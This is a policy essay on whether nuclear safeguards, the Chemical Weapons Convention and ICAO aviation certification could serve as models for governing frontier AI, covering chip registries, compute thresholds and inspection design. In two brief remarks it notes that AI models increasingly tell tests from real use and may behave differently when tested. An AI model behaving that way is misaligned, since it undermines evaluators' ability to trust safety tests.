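*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, released in 2025) sets out an AI version of the regime in some detail, including an International AI Agency that would set standards for frontier AI, check that countries follow them, and help spread the benefits. Belfield compares training a model with enriching uranium, since both need a scarce input and a large, energy-intensive plant. Chips come from even fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item that the main nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

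A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency leverage. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. A country could not evade this for long by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years or even months. Most electronics would be unaffected, since only about one chip in 400,000 is advanced enough to be covered.

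The accounting would start with a registry in which each advanced chip had a unique number. Sellers would report every transfer of a chip, from its manufacture to its destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last registered holder would be responsible. Auditors would check a random sample of chips in person.

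New hardware could do some of the work of seals and cameras. An auditor could send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply, which would take longer if someone had moved the chip far away. Chips could also be designed to work together only in limited numbers, or to stop working without a regularly renewed permit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using controls like these as a "Compute Pause Button" to stop dangerous training runs. It acknowledges that some of the mechanisms, especially the hardware, are not ready.

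Belfield does not expect inspectors in data centres soon. National AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and remote monitoring would follow. He points out that the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its standard inspection agreement. He also thinks the AI agency would more likely be made up of US allies without China, because of mutual hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage.

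Leaving China out would change the purpose of Belfield's agency. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by the nuclear analyst Panda and James McKeon, distinguishes IAEA safeguards, which check that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, from arms control, in which rivals agree on limits and on how to check each other. AI researchers often borrow from both without separating them. Arms control has no standard method of inspection. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required very intrusive checks, while the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban works remotely. Without China, the agency could reassure allies about each other's companies, but limits on American and Chinese AI would need a separately negotiated arms control agreement.

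### How many chips does a large training run need?

When Belfield wrote, the largest training runs used about 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips needed for a run of that size depends on their speed, the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves in practice:

chips = total operations ÷ (top speed × utilisation × seconds)

Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If each chip runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations, so the run needs about 12,900 chips. The older H100 is slower, so the run would need more of them. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the B200's speed but makes each operation less precise.

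| Chip and number format | Top speed, operations per second | Chips for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 29,000 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 12,900 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6,400 |

A significant quantity of plutonium metal takes up less than half a litre. By comparison, 12,900 B200s would fill about 180 racks of 72 chips and draw roughly 26 megawatts, if each chip uses 2 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling. An inspector in the building could count the racks, compare serial numbers with the registry, see how the chips were connected, and check the electricity meter against the declared use.

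The run would be harder to spot from outside. It would need less than 3 per cent of the 960-megawatt capacity of the Amazon data-centre campus pictured in Belfield's paper. Satellite images can show a campus that size, but not which of its halls is training a model.

Random audits could be an effective way to detect diverted chips. Suppose a registry lists 5 million chips and a country has moved 12,900 of them, about one in 390, to a secret site. An auditor who asked to see 900 chips chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. The IAEA's 2001 glossary used the same figure for a "high" detection probability. This supports Belfield's view that nobody needs to audit every chip. However, chips also break and owners lose track of them, so one missing chip would be weak evidence of diversion. An owner who had time to prepare could also borrow a chip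 from elsewhere to show the auditor, as with nuclear material, unless the auditor could verify the chip's identity.

Timing is a bigger problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to regulate clusters that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would finish the run in 29 days. An inspector who came once a month could arrive after the developer had trained the model and copied it. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring during training.

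### What a chip count would miss

Counting a country's chips can show how much computing it could do, but little about what the chips are doing. In one scheme that Belfield describes, the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, so thousands of busy chips could be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to know more about the work itself, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

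The registry would also miss smuggled chips and chips sold before it began. The smuggling network that Gomes describes moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. If they cost about $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 18 months if all of them were H100s. That is slow enough that one such network would not ruin the system, but several supplying the same buyer might. For chips sold before the registry began, inspectors would have to rely on each country's declaration of what it already owned, as they once did in Iraq.

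Governments would probably want exemptions too. Nuclear safeguards already let a country withdraw nuclear material for a military use that its agreement does not forbid, such as submarine fuel, though it must tell the IAEA and agree on arrangements with it. An AI treaty that exempted military data centres in the same way would leave out some of the systems that worry other countries most.

A run could also stay below the limit and still produce a dangerous model, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. This would help with known abilities, but tests may miss new ones. A developer could also split a run between companies or countries. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that "reasoning" models can gain abilities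 by using more compute when they answer, without a new training run. Counting chips also can't stop someone who already has a model's weights from copying them.

So chip accounting might give warning of a very large training run, but it could not certify that a country had no dangerous AI.

### Is AI too different?

In the Chatham House commentary *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons posed a known and measurable threat to human existence from early on, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI did. They add that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms already happening, particularly to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries, and that controlling AI too quickly could also do harm.

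Belfield answers that the leading states agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus about future models, but expects safety tests to supply the evidence. That now looks optimistic, since models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a better reply. If states could not agree on controls even after seeing Hiroshima, and later agreed because it suited them, consensus about the danger matters less than Afina and Lewis suggest.

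Afina and Lewis also argue that safeguards depend on physical material. A bomb needs specific materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. AI is mostly software with countless uses, and open release makes it even harder to contain. Belfield accepts this about the finished model but not about training, which needs costly equipment and a great deal of electricity. He is right that inspectors could monitor large training runs, but his answer depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. He says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that changed. Hatz cites researchers who favour controls on chips but see limits to the comparison with uranium, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect, and because releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

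Belfield also responds to critics who say the IAEA has already failed. He writes that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Afina and Lewis agree, although they reject the analogy. They call its safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq, and credit the agency with helping to change the behaviour of every country it caught, including Iran "thus far", with North Korea the only exception. All three wrote before the 2025 strikes on Iran. Iran has since refused to admit inspectors, which has weakened the case that the agency can change countries' behaviour, but not the case that it can detect when they stop cooperating.

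Afina and Lewis prefer other models for governing AI. AI products could go through staged release, audits and risk assessments, much as the US Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. An international body could gather evidence, as the UN's climate panel does, or regularly revise its rules, as the International Telecommunication Union does for radio. These institutions seem better suited than the IAEA to dealing with flawed commercial products. But they would not help a government that suspected a rival of training a dangerous system in secret, which is the problem most advocates of chip inspections have in mind.

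A commentary from NIPP, an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI like weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It argues that countries are competing over the inputs to AI, including compute, chip factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed for industrial competition. This is a good objection to a treaty that lists forbidden AI systems. It is weaker against chip accounting, which monitors one of those inputs, though it helps explain why a government might regard a limit on chips as a limit on its whole economy.

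Hatz's review is more favourable to the analogy, but not to copying the IAEA. Most of the works she reviews that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the idea's limitations, including the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the prominence of private companies. Many predict that several overlapping institutions will govern AI instead. She thinks nuclear history is still useful for understanding rivalry, avoiding past mistakes and making ambitious proposals respectable. The Baruch Plan failed, but it shows that serious people once considered handing a decisive technology to an international body.

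### Lessons from the test-ban talks

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The two sides failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

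Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, applies this history to a possible deal between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let a joint body monitor it. The deal would only give warning and would not require either country to stop. Both might want that if they expect the race to continue and neither expects a small lead to last. A country that thought it could win permanently would have little reason to join.

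His main concern, as in *The Manhattan Trap*, is that a close inspection exposes unrelated secrets. AI data centres are large and visible, but the same building may handle online shopping, scientific research and intelligence work. An inspector who checked its chips, network and workload could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

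Better technology does not necessarily solve this, because an AI system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run will also be good at extracting secrets from routine compliance data. A series of anonymous usage reports, combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, might reveal when a company plans to release its next model. Governments would also have to worry about what a rival with better AI could learn from the same data years later.

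Someone must then decide how much checking is enough. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban assumed the worst and called the treaty unverifiable, while supporters emphasised how difficult and risky cheating would be. Daley expects the same fight over AI, for example over what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to catch, and how quickly.

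Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool could therefore make agreement harder. This argument describes how negotiations might go but doesn't show that they must fail. Daley still considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now.

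He proposes modest remedies. Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected country should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Experts from both sides should test possible ways of cheating before political positions become fixed, publish how uncertain their results are, and keep the most useful details secret. Countries should also agree on penalties that increase with the seriousness of a breach, such as more inspections or loss of market access.

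The test ban is a somewhat encouraging precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI changes too fast for a process that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately. Panda and McKeon also recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, because they believe the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governments have more urgent work at home, where they have yet to bring AI under control.

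## What does the chemical weapons regime do, and could it be done for AI?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons without closing down the industry that could make them. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use these weapons, and had to destroy any they owned. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they comply. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who mostly visit plants under close state control, the OPCW has to monitor thousands of private factories that make dyes, plastics and medicines. An AI inspectorate would also deal mainly with private companies whose customers mostly mean no harm.

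### A ban on purposes

In the OPCW's text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against poisons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, which covers tear gas for riots. A list of banned chemicals would not have been enough, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses and a chemist could always invent a poison that was not on the list.

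Intent is hard to prove, so the rule also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but testing would not explain a tonne. Inspectors can therefore judge intent partly from how much of a chemical they find.

The rule also covers poisons that nobody has made yet. Many of the 40,000 toxic molecules that AI generated for researchers in North Carolina may not be on any official list, but a government that made one as a weapon would still break the convention. Using Novichok nerve agents as weapons was likewise already illegal when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, although the change that added Novichoks to the convention's lists took effect only in June 2020.

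### Schedules and thresholds

The lists, called schedules, determine what companies must report and which sites inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Another category covers large plants that make other organic chemicals. The amounts below are for one site in one year.

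| Category | Example | Must report above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g for most laboratories | Every reported site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Ingredients for many plastics | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

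According to UK government guidance (2025), companies must report Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the level that allows an inspection. The OPCW therefore knows about many plants that it does not routinely inspect.

### From the ink factory to the inspector

Thiodiglycol, a solvent that manufacturers use in inks and textile dyes, is also a precursor of mustard gas. It is among the Schedule 2 chemicals with the highest thresholds, 1 tonne for reporting and 10 tonnes for inspection. A factory that plans to use 12 tonnes next year to make ink would exceed both.

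Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the factory tells its government about its plan, which the government must declare to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. The declaration gives the address and building, the plant's capacity, the amount of thiodiglycol, when the factory will use it and what for. If the factory later plans an extra batch, the government must report this at least five days before work starts. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the government reports what the factory actually did.

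Governments also report national totals, including how much they traded with each country, so the OPCW can compare one country's exports with another's imports. Some of these figures didn't match. According to the World Trade Organization, OPCW members lacked a shared understanding of what "import" and "export" meant, and in 2008 they agreed on definitions just for these reports.

Because the factory uses more than 10 tonnes, inspectors must make a first visit within a year of its first declaration. The OPCW chooses the date and gives at least 48 hours' notice. A visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and a site can have no more than two routine inspections a year. The inspectors check that the factory is not making any Schedule 1 chemical, such as mustard gas, and that its use of thiodiglycol matches the declaration. They read the records, follow the pipes from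 the delivery area to the reaction vessels, examine the waste and take samples. If the factory received 12 tonnes, put 11 into ink and had half a tonne in store, they would ask where the other half tonne went.

The factory may export thiodiglycol only to buyers in member states. A country that stays out of the convention loses suppliers, which gives it a commercial reason to join. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries that meet safety standards relies on the same incentive.

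The thresholds leave gaps. Ten factories that used 9 tonnes each would report 90 tonnes in all, but none would face routine inspection. If they used 900 kg each, none would have to file a site report, though their combined 9 tonnes might show up in the national totals.

### Inspections on demand

Routine visits cover only sites that a country declares. If a member suspects cheating elsewhere, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), reports that the accused government may get only 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, to do so. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can block action.

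No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A member that requested one might have to reveal what its spies had found, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. Wasil and colleagues say the power to hold such inspections is one reason the regime has been effective. If they are right, the power must have worked by deterrence, which is very hard to measure.

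Foreign inspectors could also learn a company's trade secrets. The convention therefore allows "managed access", which lets the inspected side remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also insist that sample analysis show only whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a new medicine. But it must make a reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid doesn't breach the convention. Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements. Daley wants AI monitoring to separate evidence from secrets similarly, a property he calls "filterability".

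### Empty stockpiles and a shortage of money

The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them under OPCW verification. The original deadline was 2007, and the treaty allowed an extension to 2012. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

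Syria showed the limits of this achievement. It joined in 2013, and by the next year the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. But President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). Members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, while Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Assad. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government began to cooperate with inspectors.

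Russia may have broken the convention too. The United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council, but as of 2024 the OPCW considered the allegations "insufficiently substantiated" and had not conducted a formal inspection. Erath (2026) estimates in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993.

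*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats success in arms control as a matter of degree and notes that even the most effective agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, have violators. Destroying the stockpiles was a large success by that standard, but the convention did not stop a government with a powerful ally from using chemical weapons.

The OPCW is also short of money. In October 2026 Koblentz warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The next month the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributed the shortfall largely to unpaid American contributions and reported that the agency might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria. At least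 one other agency is affected too. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described limits on American money for two leading non-proliferation agencies, though the State Department says they advance US national security.

An AI agency that relied on American contributions would be vulnerable in the same way, and it would have to inspect the most powerful American companies. It would also need more money than the OPCW, whose annual budget would buy only about 3,000 advanced AI chips at $30,000 each. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, from the Indian authority that carries out the treaty, explains that countries with chemical weapons had to pay for both their destruction and the OPCW's checks on it. An AI agency could similarly raise money by charging the companies it inspected, though it might then become reluctant to offend them.

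### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. According to Wasil and colleagues, it has 187 members and a support office with three full-time staff. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but no one is responsible for checking the reports.

The Soviet Union joined this treaty but secretly ran a germ weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, some of it ready for intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned its scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

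In 1991 members set up a group of experts to look for ways to verify the ban, but the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it objected that inspections could expose companies' proprietary information, and that a cheat could still hide much of its work in legitimate sites it didn't have to declare. Daley points out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets.

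Wasil and colleagues conclude from these two treaties and three other agreements that verification is essential. Comparing the chemical and biological weapons treaties seems to support them, since each bans a whole class of weapons and almost every country has joined both, but two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in their records is due to inspectors. The treaties differ in much more than their inspections. Biology is harder to monitor, and an army might value germs differently from gas. The biological treaty also had to restrain the Soviet Union during the Cold War, whereas the chemical one entered into force after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

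Counting violations would not show whether inspections work either. Inspectors find violations, so a treaty with inspectors can look worse than one whose members cheat undetected. Governments that plan to cheat may also stay out of a treaty with inspections. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only when it faced the threat of American air strikes.

Inspectors might have missed Biopreparat, just as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme while they were checking the sites it had declared. The two treaties do show that, without inspections, other countries may have to wait for a spy or a defector to reveal a violation. This is a good reason to want inspections in an AI treaty, but it does not prove that they would work.

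### An AI convention on the same plan

An AI treaty could also begin by banning systems according to their purpose. Members would agree never to develop, supply or use an AI system intended to create weapons of mass destruction or to attack essential services such as power grids. The ban would exempt protective work, including vaccine research and security testing. A system's abilities and safeguards would also have to fit its stated purpose, much as the types and quantities of chemicals must under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For example, a company that said it was building a tutor for schoolchildren would struggle to justify training the model on ways to make viruses more contagious.

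Part of this ban already exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members from helping anyone "in any way" to do what it prohibits, so a government that knowingly supplied AI for designing a chemical weapon would break it. But the convention doesn't require AI developers to report what their models can do, or give the OPCW power to test those models.

Tiered lists could fill that gap. A version for AI might look like this:

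| Chemical category | Possible AI category | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Systems built specifically for a dangerous task, such as designing nerve agents | Government permission, only for protective work |
| Schedule 2 | Specialised tools with both uses, such as those that design proteins or find software flaws | Report customers and purposes, accept inspection |
| Schedule 3 | General-purpose models that perform well on tests of dangerous abilities | Report results and safeguards, accept inspection |
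| Other organic chemicals | Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute | Report the training run, accept inspection above a higher limit |

If the last category had the same tenfold gap between reporting and inspection thresholds as Schedule 2, developers might have to report training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and accept inspectors above 10²⁶. They would declare large runs in advance, as the ink factory declares its plans. A council like the OPCW's could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced industries in each region, which would give the United States and China a vote but no veto.

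Inspectors could protect a developer's secrets by running a fixed set of tests on the company's own computers and taking away only the results. They would not need a copy of the weights. This resembles a chemical analysis that shows only whether listed substances are present, but the evidence would be weaker because a model may behave differently in a test than in normal use.

The notice period would also be a bigger problem for AI. A chemical plant has trouble removing every trace of a banned substance in 48 hours, but a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and could be transferred off-site over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. Inspectors would need records that a company could not secretly alter. Daley, for example, proposes tamper-evident records of how developers use their chips and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

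The lists would also need much faster revision than the chemical schedules, where the addition of Novichoks took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Wasil and colleagues recommend that an AI agency have strong technical staff who can follow new developments. The ban by purpose would still apply while the lists were being updated, as it did with Novichoks.

### A model with no single purpose

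A ban by purpose can cover something with many uses. Thiodiglycol has no single purpose, so its treatment under the convention depends on what the person holding it means to do. An AI treaty could apply the same test to general-purpose models, which their developers intend for almost everything. The ban could then cover a company that adapted a model to design nerve agents, or a customer who asked one for help designing them.

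A tonne of thiodiglycol that goes into ink can't also go into mustard gas, so inspectors can treat an unexplained surplus as a possible sign of weapons production. An AI model, however, can help an insurer and a terrorist on the same day, leaving no surplus to find. The person who intends harm may also be one of millions of users, none of whom inspectors could realistically visit. A ban by purpose would therefore do little to control a general-purpose model before someone misuses it.

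The convention's treatment of ordinary chemical plants offers a better precedent. Large plants must report even if they make nothing on the schedules. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a US government rule, this is meant to identify plants capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors. Nobody has to show that the owner intends harm. An AI treaty could likewise require reports and tests for general-purpose models because of what they can do. It could apply the ban by purpose to specialised systems and to people who misuse general-purpose models.

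This combination would inherit problems from both approaches. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysed whether governments should regulate AI models or their uses, and found serious objections to each. Rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so, even though their advocates hope to spare developers from burdensome licences and technical standards. An AI treaty could limit this burden by banning only a few very dangerous purposes and leaving hiring, lending and other everyday uses to national law.

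### Would armies give it up?

Chemical weapons were easier to ban than AI would be because, as Erath notes, most people think they have little military value. AI has a great deal of military value, and Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the heavy American and Chinese investment in it to its potential to make a state much more powerful. Neither country would give up that potential as readily as it gave up chemical weapons.

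Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is nonetheless the rational choice for the United States and China. If they are right, a treaty could succeed even though AI is useful to armies. But the chemical convention is weak evidence for this, since its members mostly gave up weapons they did not expect to need.

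The chemical weapons regime is a better precedent for a narrower deal to keep AI from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Almost every country has already renounced both, so armies would give up little. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, still considers calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Biopreparat, which ran a secret Soviet germ weapons programme, gives some grounds for doubt, because a government with such a programme could use AI in it and declare nothing. Tests of commercial models would not detect the programme, but they could make it harder for terrorists to get the same help from those models.

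## What does the aviation regime do, and could it be done for AI?

The Chicago Convention of 1944 lets an aircraft certified in one country fly to others without a new inspection in each. In return, every country must supervise its own aircraft, pilots and airlines to a common minimum standard. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the convention created, writes the standards and audits the national regulators. Chemical weapons inspectors visit factories, but ICAO's auditors check whether governments inspect properly. An AI version would therefore keep foreign inspectors out of the leading companies.

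### From proposal to standard

Fifty-two governments negotiated the convention in about a month, and 193 countries now belong to ICAO. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices on subjects from runway markings to pilots' licences.

A new standard usually starts with a proposal from a country or a technical panel. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, a commission of 19 experts considers it and makes a recommendation to the ICAO Council, which has 36 member states. Countries and international organisations review the draft during this process, according to ULC, the Polish aviation regulator. Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* adds that the final recommendation comes with impact assessments and an implementation plan.

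Adopting a standard takes a two-thirds vote of the Council, or 24 states. Under the convention (text on PacLII), the standard takes effect within about three months, or later if the Council chooses. It is blocked only if a majority of all member states object, so a country that does nothing has in effect agreed. Amending the convention itself is much harder, because at least two-thirds of the member states must ratify the change.

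An AI treaty could use the aviation regime's method to update technical rules without a new round of ratification. But an aviation standard typically takes two years from proposal to adoption, and in that time developers would have released and replaced several generations of AI models.

### The right to differ

Under Article 38, a country that cannot or will not follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO of the difference. If ICAO amends a standard, a country that does not change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells all the other members.

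A government can opt out of ICAO's standards and keep its own rules, but its airlines may lose the right to fly abroad. Under Article 33, countries must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences, but only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. An aircraft that falls short of an airworthiness standard must carry a list of its defects with its certificate, and it needs permission to enter another country.

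Albisinni (2022) calls the standards highly effective but not formally binding, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats them as "presumptively binding" on members. In practice, a country that has not declared that its own rules differ from a standard has little excuse for ignoring it.

### Auditing the regulators

ICAO audits each country to check whether it has the laws, inspectors and technical expertise to supervise aviation, and publishes the results. Auditors can flag a "significant safety concern" if a government seems unable to oversee its airlines, airports or air traffic control. In 2025 the average score was 69 per cent, according to ICAO. The most common weaknesses were failure to fix known problems, too few qualified staff and too little routine inspection.

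Countries that do badly in an audit can get help. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and three other countries donated courses.

ICAO cannot ground an unsafe aircraft, however. According to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021), it has no power to close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety. The convention leaves each state sovereign over its own airspace. In a narrow exception for legal disputes, every member must bar an airline if the Council finds that it has not complied with a final ruling on appeal.

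### Closing the market

The pressure to comply comes mainly from countries with large aviation markets. The FAA sends its own assessors to check whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. It puts countries that pass in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2. The rating applies to the regulator, so a well-run airline can suffer because its government has too few inspectors.

Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at the same level, under closer surveillance, but may not add or change services. Airlines that don't yet fly there cannot start. Either group can still offer new services by hiring an aircraft and crew from an airline properly supervised by the United States or a Category 1 country.

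Mexico shows how well this works. The FAA downgraded the country's safety rating in 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from expanding their American routes (unomasuno, *FAA terminó la evaluación aérea de México, podría perder categoría 1*, 2026). Mexico regained Category 1 in 2023, and the FAA assessed it again in August 2026. Mexico has kept the rating for now but must fix 21 problems before a final decision in February 2027 (El Imparcial, *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea*, 2026). Na’a reported in October that the government would increase the regulator's budget and hire 100 people (*México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU*, 2026). American auditors are due back on 16 December (El Financiero, *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?*, 2026).

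The threat of losing routes evidently gets a government's attention, but it has been less effective at producing lasting change. In El Imparcial's *SICT admite que fallas en aviación se repiten desde hace 15 años* (2026), a Mexican official, Tania Carro, concedes that the findings are the same as last time.

The FAA's threat also applies to only some countries. Broderick counted 78 countries in Category 1 and five in Category 2 in *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*, together less than half of ICAO's membership. The FAA assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats jointly with American carriers. A country whose airlines don't want access to the American market has little to fear from the FAA, though it may still want access to Europe or China, which have related rules.

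### How much safer does it make flying?

Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers on 38 million flights in 2025. ICAO counted 85 accidents, down from 95 the year before, and the rate fell from 2.6 to 2.2 per million departures. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of those deaths to one Air India crash at Ahmedabad.

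Fatal accidents are so rare that a change from one year to the next is weak evidence about whether safety is improving. If the underlying average were seven fatal accidents a year, chance would produce ten or more in about one year in six, and four or fewer about as often. Deaths also vary widely, and ICAO (2025) gives only 72 for 2023, less than a fifth of the 2025 total. Counts also depend on definitions. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), recorded 51 accidents in 2025, far fewer than ICAO, but eight fatal ones, twice ICAO's count.

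Flying has undoubtedly become safer over the long term. Trager and colleagues cite a fall from 41 accidents worldwide in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, and treat it as a sign that a similar regime could work for AI. But nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without ICAO. 1944 was a wartime year, and flying has since gained jet engines, better radar and flight simulators. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, and investigators share what they learn from accidents.

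Common standards have not produced equal safety. Observer24's *Africa leads global aviation accident rates in 2025* puts Africa's five-year average at 9.37 accidents per million flights, about seven times the North American average of 1.33 given in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Trager and colleagues credit much of the safety record to national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together. ICAO deserves the most credit where safety depends on everyone following the same rule, as in air traffic control. Its audits may well help too, but the accident figures are not enough to prove that they do.

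### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would do for AI regulators roughly what ICAO and the FAA do for aviation regulators. They call this jurisdictional certification, and it covers civilian AI only. It would work as follows:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. The new organisation works with regulators and companies to agree on minimum standards.
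3. Its auditors check whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. They certify the country, not its companies or models.
4. Members ban imports of AI from uncertified countries, and of other goods whose supply chains include such AI.
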